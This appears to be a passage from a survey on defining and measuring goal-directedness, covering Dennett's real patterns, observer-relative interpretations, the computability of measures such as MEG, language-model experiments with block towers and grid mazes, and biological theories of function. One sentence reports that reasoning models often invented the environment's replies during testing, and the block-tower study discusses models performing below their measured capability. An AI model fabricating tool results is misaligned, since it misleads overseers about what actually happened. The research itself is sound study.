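Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern can be objective even if people can see it only from a certain stance. He illustrates this with pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, a program prints ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produces five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "five bars, except for these dots" takes fewer if there are few exceptions. Specifying which dots are wrong takes about 70 bits for 9 dots and about 725 bits for 225 dots. If half the dots are wrong, it takes about 895 bits, and describing the bars uses up the small saving.

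Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People see the bars at a glance, but would probably miss them if someone rewrote the dots as a string of letters and digits. The bars would still be there for anyone who converted the string back.

On this view, goals are patterns of the same kind. Dennett imagines an enormous Game of Life board whose cells form a computer that plays chess against itself. Applying the rules of the game predicts every cell perfectly but takes a vast amount of calculation. Someone who realises that the board is playing chess can work out the best move and translate it back into cells. This is much faster, though less reliable because the program may play badly. Observers who never think of chess will miss this pattern, but anyone who uses it will predict the board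 well.

Martínez and a co-author derive a criterion for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data given other information. Like universal priors, these lengths depend on the programming language, but switching languages changes them by at most a fixed number of bits. A switch could therefore eliminate a saving of 175 bits on one picture, but not a saving that keeps growing as the data accumulate.

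Two observers can also find different real patterns in the same behaviour. Suppose Jones and Brown predict what Ella will do by attributing different beliefs and desires to her. Jones uses a simple account and treats more of her behaviour as noise, while Brown uses a more complicated one and makes fewer mistakes. Both do far better than chance. When their predictions differ, sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown is, and neither can find a way to use these results to improve. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs, and that an observer chooses between them on practical grounds.

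The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett rejects the comparison because the two scales never give conflicting temperatures, whereas Jones and Brown may make opposite predictions, even about whether Ella will kill herself.

The rival accounts can still be compared by total length, counting the bits needed to state each account and to correct its mistakes. Suppose Jones's account takes 50 bits to state and gets one yes-or-no prediction in ten wrong, while Brown's takes 500 bits and gets one in twenty wrong. If the mistakes are random, correcting them takes an average of 0.47 bits per prediction for Jones and 0.29 for Brown. Brown's account therefore has the shorter total after about 2,500 predictions. This result depends on the record, not on the observer. Dennett's indeterminacy remains if the totals are about equal,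 or if the effort of using an account also counts.

### The fit between a model and a system

Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical. They argue that if several interpretations can predict a system equally well, no measurement can show which goals it objectively has. A measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time, and a mouse may want cheese in general or one kind of cheese. They ask how to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an extra condition. An experiment often can. If a maze has only ever contained cheddar, a mouse that wants cheddar behaves like one that wants any cheese, but putting brie in a nearer corner would distinguish them. If no possible situation would distinguish two goals, it isn't clear that there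 is any difference to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard object that specifying goals so precisely is impractical outside toy examples, but this difficulty doesn't show that go, as a property of the system, depends on the observer.

They also tried to find goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance, so they concluded that goals are not directly encoded in the weights. But running a network on both tasks would presumably show which one it had learned. If so, the weights do determine the answer, and the classifier failed to extract it.

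They are right that the scores are relative, but that doesn't make the scores subjective. A MEG score depends on a utility function, a list of options and a set of variables, much as a velocity depends on a frame of reference, and physicists don't regard velocity as subjective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 moves at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone who gives a different figure for the same frame has made a mistake. Likewise, the mouse that runs to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 nats relative to the stated utility function, options and variables, whoever the observer is.

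The analogy with velocity is incomplete, though. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert a velocity relative to the train into one relative to the track, but no general rule converts a MEG score for one set of variables into the score for another. At best, inequalities relate the two scores. For example, if every utility function over the targets is allowed, adding a target can't lower the score, because all the earlier functions are still available. Observers in different frames also agree about how fast two trains are approaching each other, but nobody has identified a corresponding fact about goals that holds in all reasonable frames.

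Rajcic and Søgaard don't consider the measures misguided and are open to using them as practical tools in suitable settings if the assumptions are clear. In practice, this is close to the view that goal-directedness is objective relative to stated choices.

### Interpretation maps

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo make the observer's contribution an explicit part of the definition. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent can't see the state of the world directly but receives evidence about it and earns rewards that depend on the state and on its actions. The observer proposes a POMDP and an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each internal state m of a machine a probability distribution ψ(h | m) over the world's hidden states h.

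The interpretation has to meet two conditions. One is that the beliefs follow Bayes' rule. If the machine takes action a in state m, receives input i and moves to state m′, then

ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ_h κ(h′, i | h, a) ψ(h | m) ÷ the same sum added up over all h′.

Here κ(h′, i | h, a) is the probability, in the proposed problem, that after action a the hidden state changes from h to h′ and the machine receives input i. The other condition is that the machine's action in each state is optimal for the belief the map assigns to that state.

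Their worked example, based on a problem by Edward Sondik, is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. The map treats the number as the machine's probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. Suppose the number is 0.5, so the machine takes action 2. In the proposed problem, the next hidden state is then 1 with probability 0.45. Input 1 has probability 0.9 if that state is 1, and 0.4 if it is 2. After input 1, Bayes' rule gives

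0.45 × 0.9 ÷ (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

The machine's own rule also changes its number from 0.5 to 0.648. If the rule gave 0.7 instead, this interpretation would fail, even if the observer preferred it.

The beliefs have to be consistent but can be false, because the machine's actions need to be optimal only in the problem the observer proposes, which may differ from the machine's actual environment. This allows for a mouse that searches for cheese where there is none, a case MEG handles badly because it uses the actual probabilities. But the beliefs have to follow Bayes' rule exactly, so a system that updates only approximately has no interpretation under that map.

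Any deterministic machine can meet these conditions with a suitable choice of hidden state, map and reward. Let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's internal state, let the map assign each internal state a belief that is certain of its copy, and let the reward be 1 for the action the machine takes in that state and 0 for any other. The belief always updates correctly because the copy changes along with the machine, and every action the machine takes is optimal. This is Shah's construction with beliefs added. Biehl and Virgo can accept the result because they apply the word "agent" to the pair of a machine and a decision problem, not to the machine alone. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also studies when one can treat a system as if it were an agent, but interprets only its outward behaviour.

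### Priors, variables and computing power

Saying that goal-directedness is observer-relative can mean that it depends on the observer's priors, variables or computing power, and these have different consequences.

Evidence can often resolve disagreement between observers with different priors. In the gridworld experiments, the direct route to the magenta balloon favoured an agent by about 940 to 1, so an observer who started out 1 per cent sure that the triangle was an agent would end up about 90 per cent sure. More evidence would bring that observer still closer to one who started with equal odds. Disagreement about the weights within each class can last longer. If an observer's list of goals omits the right one, no amount of evidence will add it. With a universal prior, the interpreter limits how strongly any record can favour an agent.

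When two observers record different variables, collecting more of the same data doesn't remove that difference. Someone who records only which side the mouse ends up on will never discover that it follows the cheese, even after a million runs. But that person doesn't disagree about the facts with someone who also records the cheese's position. They have asked different questions, and each can check the other's answer.

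A being that could calculate the movement of every particle would never need to attribute goals to a system to predict its behavior. If a system had goals only when attributing them helped a particular observer, people would have no goals relative to this being. MEG avoids this consequence because it compares predictions from a goal with a uniform guess, not with the best prediction the observer could make. Dennett's criterion also avoids it, because a short description exists even for an observer who doesn't need it.

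However, Orseau and colleagues suggest that one could choose a prior that reflects the observer's background knowledge and computational limits. The same record might then favour the agent hypothesis for a person and the device hypothesis for a much faster computer, even if they agreed on the variables and every observation and neither had made a mistake.

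## What can be computed, and what has been measured in language models

An observer's computing power affects which description of a system is convenient and also limits which definitions the observer can apply at all. A quantity is incomputable if no program gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. A problem is intractable if a program can solve it, but the time needed grows so fast with the size of the case that even moderately sized cases take too long. It is tractable but demanding if the time grows slowly enough that more computing power is all one needs.

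### Incomputable, intractable and expensive calculations

The Bayesian test is incomputable in its most general form, which weighs every device that a program can describe. The observer has to add up the predictions of all these programs, but some of them run forever without producing one, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs eventually stop. The observer can run all the programs for longer and longer and add each contribution as it arrives, but never knows how much is still missing. A verdict in favour of an agent is therefore provisional, because a slow program may still turn out to predict the behaviour well. Orseau and colleagues introduce this version "ignoring computational limitations" and mention the speed prior as a computable alternative.

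The test also requires finding the best actions for each goal, and how hard this is depends on what the agent can see. If the agent sees the full state of its environment, as in the gridworld, a computer can find them by working backwards from the last step. The time this takes grows roughly with the number of steps, the number of actions and the square of the number of states, so the calculation is feasible, though it can take a lot of computing.

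If the agent sees only part of the state, its best action can depend on everything it has observed so far. With four actions and two possible observations per step, there are 16,384 deterministic policies for three steps and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ for five. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in such problems is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is fixed and no larger than the number of states. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists. When the number of steps is unlimited, no program can always determine whether some policy does better than a given threshold, as Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999. Yes-or-no problems that are incomputable in this way are called undecidable.

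Their proof also covers agents that discount later utility, as Orseau and colleagues' agents do. With discounting, an observer can ignore the distant future and still calculate each action's value to any desired accuracy. But the formula for an agent's likelihood depends on how many actions are tied for best, and an observer can't confirm an exact tie from approximate values, however accurate they are.

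In the causal test, the experimenter only has to observe which policy the system adopts, without doing any planning. The difficulty is the number of experiments, because showing that there is no arrow between two variables means trying every setting of all the others, including mechanisms. If a yes-or-no variable depends on m other yes-or-no variables, its mechanism can take 2^(2^m) deterministic forms, which is 16 for two causes and about 4.3 billion for five. For a frozen language model, the training process is the part that adapts, so each setting would require another training run.

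Flint's definition requires knowing where a system goes from every state in the basin. In Conway's Game of Life, this can be incomputable even for one starting board, because the board may contain a computer and reach the target set only if the computer's program stops. A closed ten-by-ten board avoids this problem because it has only 2¹⁰⁰ states, but that is still too many to check one at a time. Sampling takes far less computation. If 300 random starting boards all reach the target, one can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of boards do, although the remaining 1 per cent may include the disturbances that matter most.

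One can also estimate optimization power by drawing outcomes from the baseline and counting those at least as good as the one attained. But for a k-bit result, outcomes that good appear only about once in 2^k draws. Measuring a 10-bit result therefore takes a few thousand draws, and measuring a 100-bit result takes more than any computer could make. Sampling fails for the results that seem most in need of explanation, though one can calculate their probability directly if the baseline is simple enough, as with coin flips.

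Computing MEG requires access to the environment and a practical way to find the most random policies. MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm only for fully observed tasks, and say it may be intractable when there are many variables. When a neural network represents an unknown utility function, the score is only a lower bound, so a low score may just mean that the search for a utility function failed. In a large task, one would also have to estimate expected utilities by sampling, and sampling error could push the estimated bound above the true value.

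### A language model's own text

The text a language model writes is the easiest record of its behaviour to collect. The model writes this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the text is the sequence of its actions. Any behaviour can get a high score when the targets include the actions.

For MEG, one can work out exactly what the score would be. Let π(text) be the probability that the model writes a particular text of fixed length after a fixed prompt, and choose the utility function U(text) = log π(text). The policy π_β with β = 1 then has the same probabilities as the model itself. No other prediction can do better on average, so

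MEG = number of tokens × log n − entropy of the text,

where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The score measures how predictable the text is and nothing else. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a model that always writes the same 100 tokens scores 1,082 nats, whether they form a plan for a bank robbery or repeat the word "banana". Developers could also raise the score by lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens more likely still.

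Targets provide evidence about goals only if they lie outside the text, such as whether a program passes its tests, so the observer needs an environment in which text has such effects. Working backwards through the possible states, as MEG's algorithm does, is also infeasible, because a model's next token can depend on everything written so far and there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of only ten tokens. Researchers therefore built other measures to get figures for real language models.

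### Sparse and dense training

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn, 2024) reports preliminary results from two simulated environments. Xu and Rivera (2024) extended their classifier from small decision problems to language models.

In the decision problems, they had compared the best policies for random rewards with policies picked at random. For language models, they had in mind comparing policies that do well under sparse rewards, which only a few states provide, with policies that do well under dense ones. Sparse rewards should favour far-sighted policies, because many steps may separate an action from its reward.

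As a substitute for rewards, Xu and Rivera varied how much of each text a model learned from. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on a set of mathematics problems. A sparse version learned from its error on one random token in each sequence, and a dense version learned from its errors on all the tokens. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart by their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. On models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems, the classifier's score for sparse training was highest for models trained on one token, lower for those trained on ten and lowest for those trained on all of them. They report that accuracy above 70 per cent is possible for the dense version.

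The classifier therefore detects something about training that carries over to new data, but this is probably not goal-directedness. When rewards in a decision problem are sparse, early actions matter because they affect a distant reward. In ordinary next-token training, a model that learns from one random token only has to predict that token from the text before it. It is not rewarded for choosing earlier tokens that help with later ones, so sparseness is no longer linked to far-sightedness.

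### Performance compared with capability

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Two of the researchers had already taken part in this debate, Tom Everitt as a co-author of MEG and Rohin Shah through his argument about coherence. Their score is

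GD = (E[R] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_capable] − E[R_random]),

where R is the model's return on the task, R_random is the return from random actions, and R_capable is the return the model would get if it made full use of its capabilities. For example, suppose a random choice of blocks makes a tower 15 centimetres tall on average, the model's towers average 17, and its measured abilities would allow 18. The score is 2/3, even if a perfect builder could reach 19.

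The experiments took place in a simulated world with three to five blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and a model can measure it as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the height. There were four main tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Separate tests of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible two-block tower | Estimate one block's height |
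| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height between two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | List, evaluate and select arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Find such an arrangement and build it, despite random errors and distracting text | The same three, and build a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights | All of the above |

For the first task, Everitt and colleagues recorded the errors each model made when it only had to estimate a block's height. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the task. In each one, they added recorded errors to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and calculated the true height of the tower those blocks made. The average of these tower heights is the return that the model's measuring ability would allow.

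Dividing blocks between two towers of nearly equal height is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. But with five blocks, a model can list all 15 possible arrangements. Worst-case results often tell us little about cases this small.

In March and April 2025, they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on the information-gathering and combined tasks were small enough that they might be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take several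 measurements, but built a poor pair of towers without taking more. In a run of the information-gathering task, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the best tower.

Goal-directedness scores differed from raw task performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than the other models at planning and building together, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order, with some exceptions, on a test of how persistently they rebuilt a falling tower. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its measured ability.

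The amount of text the models had to process wasn't the main cause of their weaker performance on the full task. Everitt and colleagues tested this on the Gemini models by leading them through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

A harder problem is that the separate tests of capability also depend on effort. A model that is equally careless in both settings would score 1, because its carelessness would also lower the estimate of its capability. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. The drop in measurements supports this assumption, but it can't show that any model did its best on the short tasks. The score also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep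 its answers short, as they may have, stopping after one measurement could reflect that goal rather than a lack of goals.

Everitt and colleagues excluded runs in which a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. They also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. The results describe a group of models from April 2025 or earlier in one simple environment, so they don't show how later models would score.

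### Probing a model's map and plans

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds evidence from inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid. It received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

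The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floors to 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. The experimenters suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

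They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. On 11-by-11 grids, a non-linear probe identified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly and a linear one 39.1 per cent. The resulting maps often marked several squares near the goal as the goal, but the best guess was on average less than two squares away, even on the largest grids.

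These maps can help distinguish a model that isn't pursuing the goal from one that represents things in the wrong places. The table compares the model's moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the map the probe recovered.

| Grid size | Optimal on the real grid | Optimal on the recovered map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
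| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the wrong moves were right according to the recovered map, and the study concludes that inaccurate representations explain a substantial share of the failures. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because in a corridor with two ways to go, a map with the goal in a random place would favour the wrong direction about half the time. The recovered map also fits the model's moves no better overall than the real grid does, and on small grids it fits them worse. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improves the fit, but also makes it easier for a move to suit at least one of them.

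Other probes tested for plans. A probe identified the next move 66.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5 per cent before reasoning and 25 per cent by chance. The best result for five moves in a row was only 7.3 per cent, from activations recorded before reasoning, though random guessing would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time.

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. To test for this, the experimenters replaced some activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing one layer at the positions they had probed did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. The activations contain a rough map of the grid, but it remains unclear whether the model makes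 its choices using the map that the probes found.

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to detect goals in up to 1,000 small networks by probing their weights, the fixed numbers that a network acquires in training, but had no success. Each network had learned to separate one of two pairs of non-overlapping clouds of points, and neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance at identifying which pair. They allow that the probes may be at fault, but think the deeper reason is that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal.

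There is good reason to expect raw weights to be hard to read, because a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing its outputs. A layer of ten hidden units has about 3.6 million possible orders, and a probe that takes the weights in sequence gets a different list for each one. A better method might still succeed, since the gap between the two probes of GPT-OSS-20B's map shows how much the result depends on the method. Sorting points into two classes is also a doubtful example of having a goal. The networks affect nothing beyond their own answers, so their MEG for any other outcome would be zero.

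### Approximations and replacements

A method approximates a definition if more data or computing power brings its results closer to the defined value. Sampling from the baseline approximates optimization power, and a better search over utility functions brings the lower bound closer to MEG. Xu and Rivera's classifier for small decision problems approximates a likelihood ratio much like the one in the Bayesian test. Their experiment on language models doesn't approximate this ratio, because the two training methods aren't known to produce the two kinds of policy that it compares.

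Everitt and colleagues' score, GD, doesn't approximate any of the five definitions, even with more runs of the models, and it can rank systems in the opposite order from MEG. Suppose a mouse with a poor sense of smell finds the cheese 60 per cent of the time, which is the best it can do. Another mouse could find it every time but succeeds only 80 per cent of the time. The first mouse has a GD of 1 and the second 0.6, but their MEG scores are 0.02 and 0.19 nats. Everitt and colleagues intend this difference because they think earlier measures fail to separate goal-directedness from capability.

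The formula itself is less of a departure, since it multiplies the gain in expected utility over a baseline by a constant, the form required by the theorem in *Optimisation Measures*. But the constant depends on the system's capabilities, so a higher return guarantees a higher score only among systems with equal capabilities. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for capability could also deal with the mouse that ends up in the black hole whatever it does. But in that case every policy earns the same return, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score, whereas MEG gives zero.

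The 2026 study comes closest to Biehl and Virgo's proposal, which requires that a system's internal states can serve as beliefs that make its actions optimal. The recovered maps correspond to the beliefs, and checking moves against them tests whether the actions fit. But Biehl and Virgo also require beliefs to follow Bayes' rule exactly. GPT-OSS-20B is given the complete grid at every move, so an ideal reasoner in its position would know where everything is. If the blurred maps are the model's beliefs, the model fails this condition, even when it moves straight toward the goal.

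## How biology came to accept two concepts of function

Biologists' use of the word "function" is similarly unsettled. They say the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, although every healthy heart does both. Philosophers of biology argued for decades about what makes pumping the function, and many concluded that the word has two meanings, each with a proper use in science.

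Etiological accounts define a trait's function as the effect that explains why the trait exists, which in biology usually means an effect that natural selection favoured in the past. Dispositional accounts define function by what a trait does, or could do, now.

### Why the heart is there

Around 1960, Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel both assumed that an organ's function should explain why the organ is present, and that an explanation should be a deduction. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) explains why such a deduction fails. The fact that blood circulates implies that something circulates it, but not that a heart does, since an artificial pump could do the same. Adding the premise that the organ is necessary makes the deduction valid, but that premise is often false. A person with two healthy kidneys doesn't need the left one, yet its function is still to remove waste from the blood.

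Larry Wright avoided the problem in 1973 by giving up the deduction. He proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and if Z results from X's being there. Godfrey-Smith (1993) explains in *Functions* that this relies on a looser idea of explanation, in which an explanation only has to rule out some alternatives or make them less likely. Pumping can therefore help explain why animals have hearts, even though something else could have pumped the blood. Wright's formula also excludes lucky benefits, because they don't explain why a trait is there.

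However, the formula counts too many things as functions. A small rock in a fast stream might stay in place only because it holds up a larger one. By the formula, holding up the larger rock would be the small rock's function. Ruth Millikan's 1984 version excludes this case by limiting functions to things that belong to a lineage of copies. A heart's function is what earlier hearts did that led selection to preserve hearts. Karen Neander defended a similar account in 1991.

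A drawback of Millikan's restriction is that it excludes some functions acquired by learning, which Wright's formula allows. Fred Dretske had argued that a state of an animal's brain can acquire the function of indicating something if learning gives that state control over a movement because of what it indicates. But a state that one animal acquires this way has no ancestors that did the same job.

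### What the heart contributes

Cummins denied that the function of a natural object explains its presence. He imagined a block of stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed. Local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. The stone's function is to tell the time, but that would explain how the stone got there only if someone had put it there for that purpose.

He instead defined functions by their part in explaining what a larger system can do. Let A be an analysis of how a system s is able to do something. Then

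the function of x in s, relative to A, is to do F if x can do F in s, and A correctly explains the system's ability partly by citing x's ability to do F.

A worker on an assembly line might have the function of fitting doors, because fitting doors helps explain how the line produces cars. Similarly, the heart's ability to pump helps explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste.

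Nearly any effect can appear in some analysis. The heart's beat contributes to the overall sound of the circulatory system, so one could say its function is to throb. Cummins replies that talk of functions is more appropriate the more the analysis explains. An analysis explains more if the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and if the whole's ability depends largely on how the parts are organized. Analysing a noise into smaller noises does poorly on all three criteria. Cummins's reply resembles answering the trivial-goal problem by requiring a goal to be simpler than the behaviour it explains, except that Cummins offers no measure of simplicity.

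Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, objected that Cummins makes functions depend on people's interests, so that a kidney has one function for an anatomist and another for a chef. Biologists, they argued, assume that organs would have had their functions even if nobody had taken an interest in them. The objection is only partly fair, because although people choose which ability to analyse, whether a part contributes to that ability is a matter of fact.

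Bigelow and Pargetter also thought etiological accounts rely too much on the past. They argued that if a trait gets its function by evolving, biologists can't say it evolved because it had that function. They proposed that a trait's function comes from its present propensity to succeed under natural selection. A bee's sting then has a function even if the bee never uses it.

### Four test cases

The accounts give the same result for an ordinary heart but different results for the cases in the table. Most of these results come from applying the definitions, but the etiological and Cummins results for the flies come from Godfrey-Smith.

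| Case | Etiological account | Cummins's account | Present propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malformed heart that can't pump | Its function is to pump | It lacks the function of pumping | It lacks the function, unless one judges it by other hearts |
| Feathers that evolved for warmth and have just begun to help an animal glide | Warmth only | Warmth and gliding | Warmth and gliding, if gliding helps the animal survive or reproduce |
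| A working heart in a creature assembled by chance | No function | Pumping | Pumping |
| A fly's metabolism that happens to suit its climate | No function | Adjusting the fly's size | Adjusting the fly's size |

The malformed heart seems to favour the etiological account, on which the heart is failing to do its job. Godfrey-Smith replies that Cummins's account also allows for malfunction, since a part malfunctions if it can't do what other parts of the same type do to give the system its ability. But if a disease blinded every member of a species, comparing their eyes with one another would no longer show that anything was wrong, whereas on the etiological account all the eyes would still be defective.

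Traits that acquire a new use are a problem for accounts that define a trait's function by why it first evolved. Biologists often distinguish an evolutionary explanation of a trait from a functional one, which would make little sense if a function were always the reason it first evolved. Godfrey-Smith instead defines function by recent selection. Once selection begins to preserve feathers because they help with gliding, gliding becomes one of their functions, whatever feathers did originally.

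In 1987 Donald Davidson gave the best-known example of a creature made by chance, imagining that lightning in a swamp produced an exact physical copy of him. Under the etiological account, the copy's heart has no function, however well it pumps. Bigelow and Pargetter similarly object that if the theory of natural selection turned out to be false, the account would imply that no heart had ever had a biological function. A defender can answer that a definition for actual organisms doesn't have to work for imaginary ones, but this won't satisfy anyone who thinks a doctor could tell what the copy's heart was for by examining it.

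Godfrey-Smith takes the flies, a real case, from the biologist Richard Levins. In many invertebrates, heat speeds up development and makes the adults smaller. Small fruit flies dry out more easily, so being large helps in dry places. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid, so the flies are small only where it is safe. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the same effect makes the flies small where it is dangerous. The effect is an unavoidable result of their metabolism, and selection did not produce it to prevent drying. Cummins's account gives the metabolism a function in both populations because it helps explain how the flies' size varies with their surroundings, whether or not that variation helps them.

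### The case for keeping both

Godfrey-Smith argues that biologists need both concepts because they ask two questions. For example, myelin, the fatty sheath around some nerve fibres, allows signals to travel efficiently over long distances. Someone who calls this its function may be explaining why animals have myelin, or how a brain with myelin performs complex tasks. The first explanation requires evidence about selection, and the second requires evidence about how brains work. Ron Amundson and George Lauder made a related argument about anatomy in 1994: researchers can study what the parts of a jaw do without knowing what selection favoured them for.

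Philip Kitcher proposed a single account in which every function depends on design, whose source can be either human intention or natural selection. On his account, a part can have a function because selection favoured that part, or because it helps a system produced by design meet the demands placed on it. For example, if a screw falls into a machine and by luck makes a connection that the designer had overlooked, its function is to make that connection.

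Under Cummins's definition, rocks that happen to lie upstream can have the function of widening a river delta, and a mutation can have the function of making a tumour grow. Kitcher's proposal avoids these odd results because it gives neither the rocks nor the mutation a function. Godfrey-Smith accepts the results, but adds that the tumour's growth is also a malfunction relative to the effect for which selection favoured that stretch of DNA. He objects that Kitcher's account would give the lucky flies' metabolism a function but not the unlucky flies', although selection is responsible for neither effect. Kitcher's single concept therefore fits ordinary speech better, but it makes luck harder to distinguish from adaptation.

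A more recent approach bases the standards for success and failure on an organism's present organisation. In the version in Barandiaran and Rama, *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, the heart's function is to pump because the liver, lungs and other organs rely on its pumping to maintain themselves and the whole body. Since these organs also maintain the heart, pumping helps explain both how the body works and why the heart continues to exist. On this account, even the heart of a creature assembled by chance can beat too slowly, if the other organs need more blood. But the account, like the definition of goal-directedness in *A Matter of Time*, has trouble with the honeybee's sting, which kills the bee.

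Godfrey-Smith called the division into two concepts the controversial part of his view, and Christopher Boorse attacked it in 2002. There is good evidence that biologists use the word "function" in both ways, but the claim that no single account could cover both uses is less secure.

### Parts with functions and wholes with goals

A function is not the same as a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Behaviour can have both. Plankton, for example, change their depth each day, and Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that a behaviour's goal and function can differ.

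Nagel's account of goal-directedness, which resembles Flint's, concerns whole systems. It requires plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach a goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistent if internal adjustments keep it on course when something disturbs it. For example, the human body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. Nagel added another condition, orthogonality, to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. It requires, roughly, that the disturbance and the correction could vary independently. The marble fails this condition because its position fixes the force that pushes it back.

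Okasha considers this condition obscure and thinks no version of the approach has succeeded. A successful version would have to exclude the marble, identify a single goal, and allow for goals that a system never reaches. For example, a salmon may head for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up.

Okasha also doubts that goal-directed processes have anything important in common. Learning how a tadpole becomes a frog reveals nothing about how a salmon finds its way home, and people readily see purposes that aren't there. *Portia* spiders, for instance, seem to survey the ground and plan a detour to their prey, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision. He concludes that goal-directedness is a real scientific category only if these processes share an internal mechanism, and that the most promising candidate is an inner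 state that represents the goal.

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) want to describe goal-directedness before deciding what mechanism explains it. Genes direct the song in some bird species, and young birds learn it in others, so a definition that required either mechanism might settle an empirical question in advance. This danger seems small, because researchers could still find out how each species acquires its song, and only the label "goal-directed" would depend on the answer.

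Their own description starts from a formula by Nagel, in which a part has a function only if the system has a goal and the part contributes to it. They add that the system must act on its surroundings, and that its actions can be right or wrong, early or late, too strong or too weak. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein exposed to blood when a vessel tears. The sequence is a reliable sign of injury, but platelets do not detect the injury itself, so mistakes are possible.

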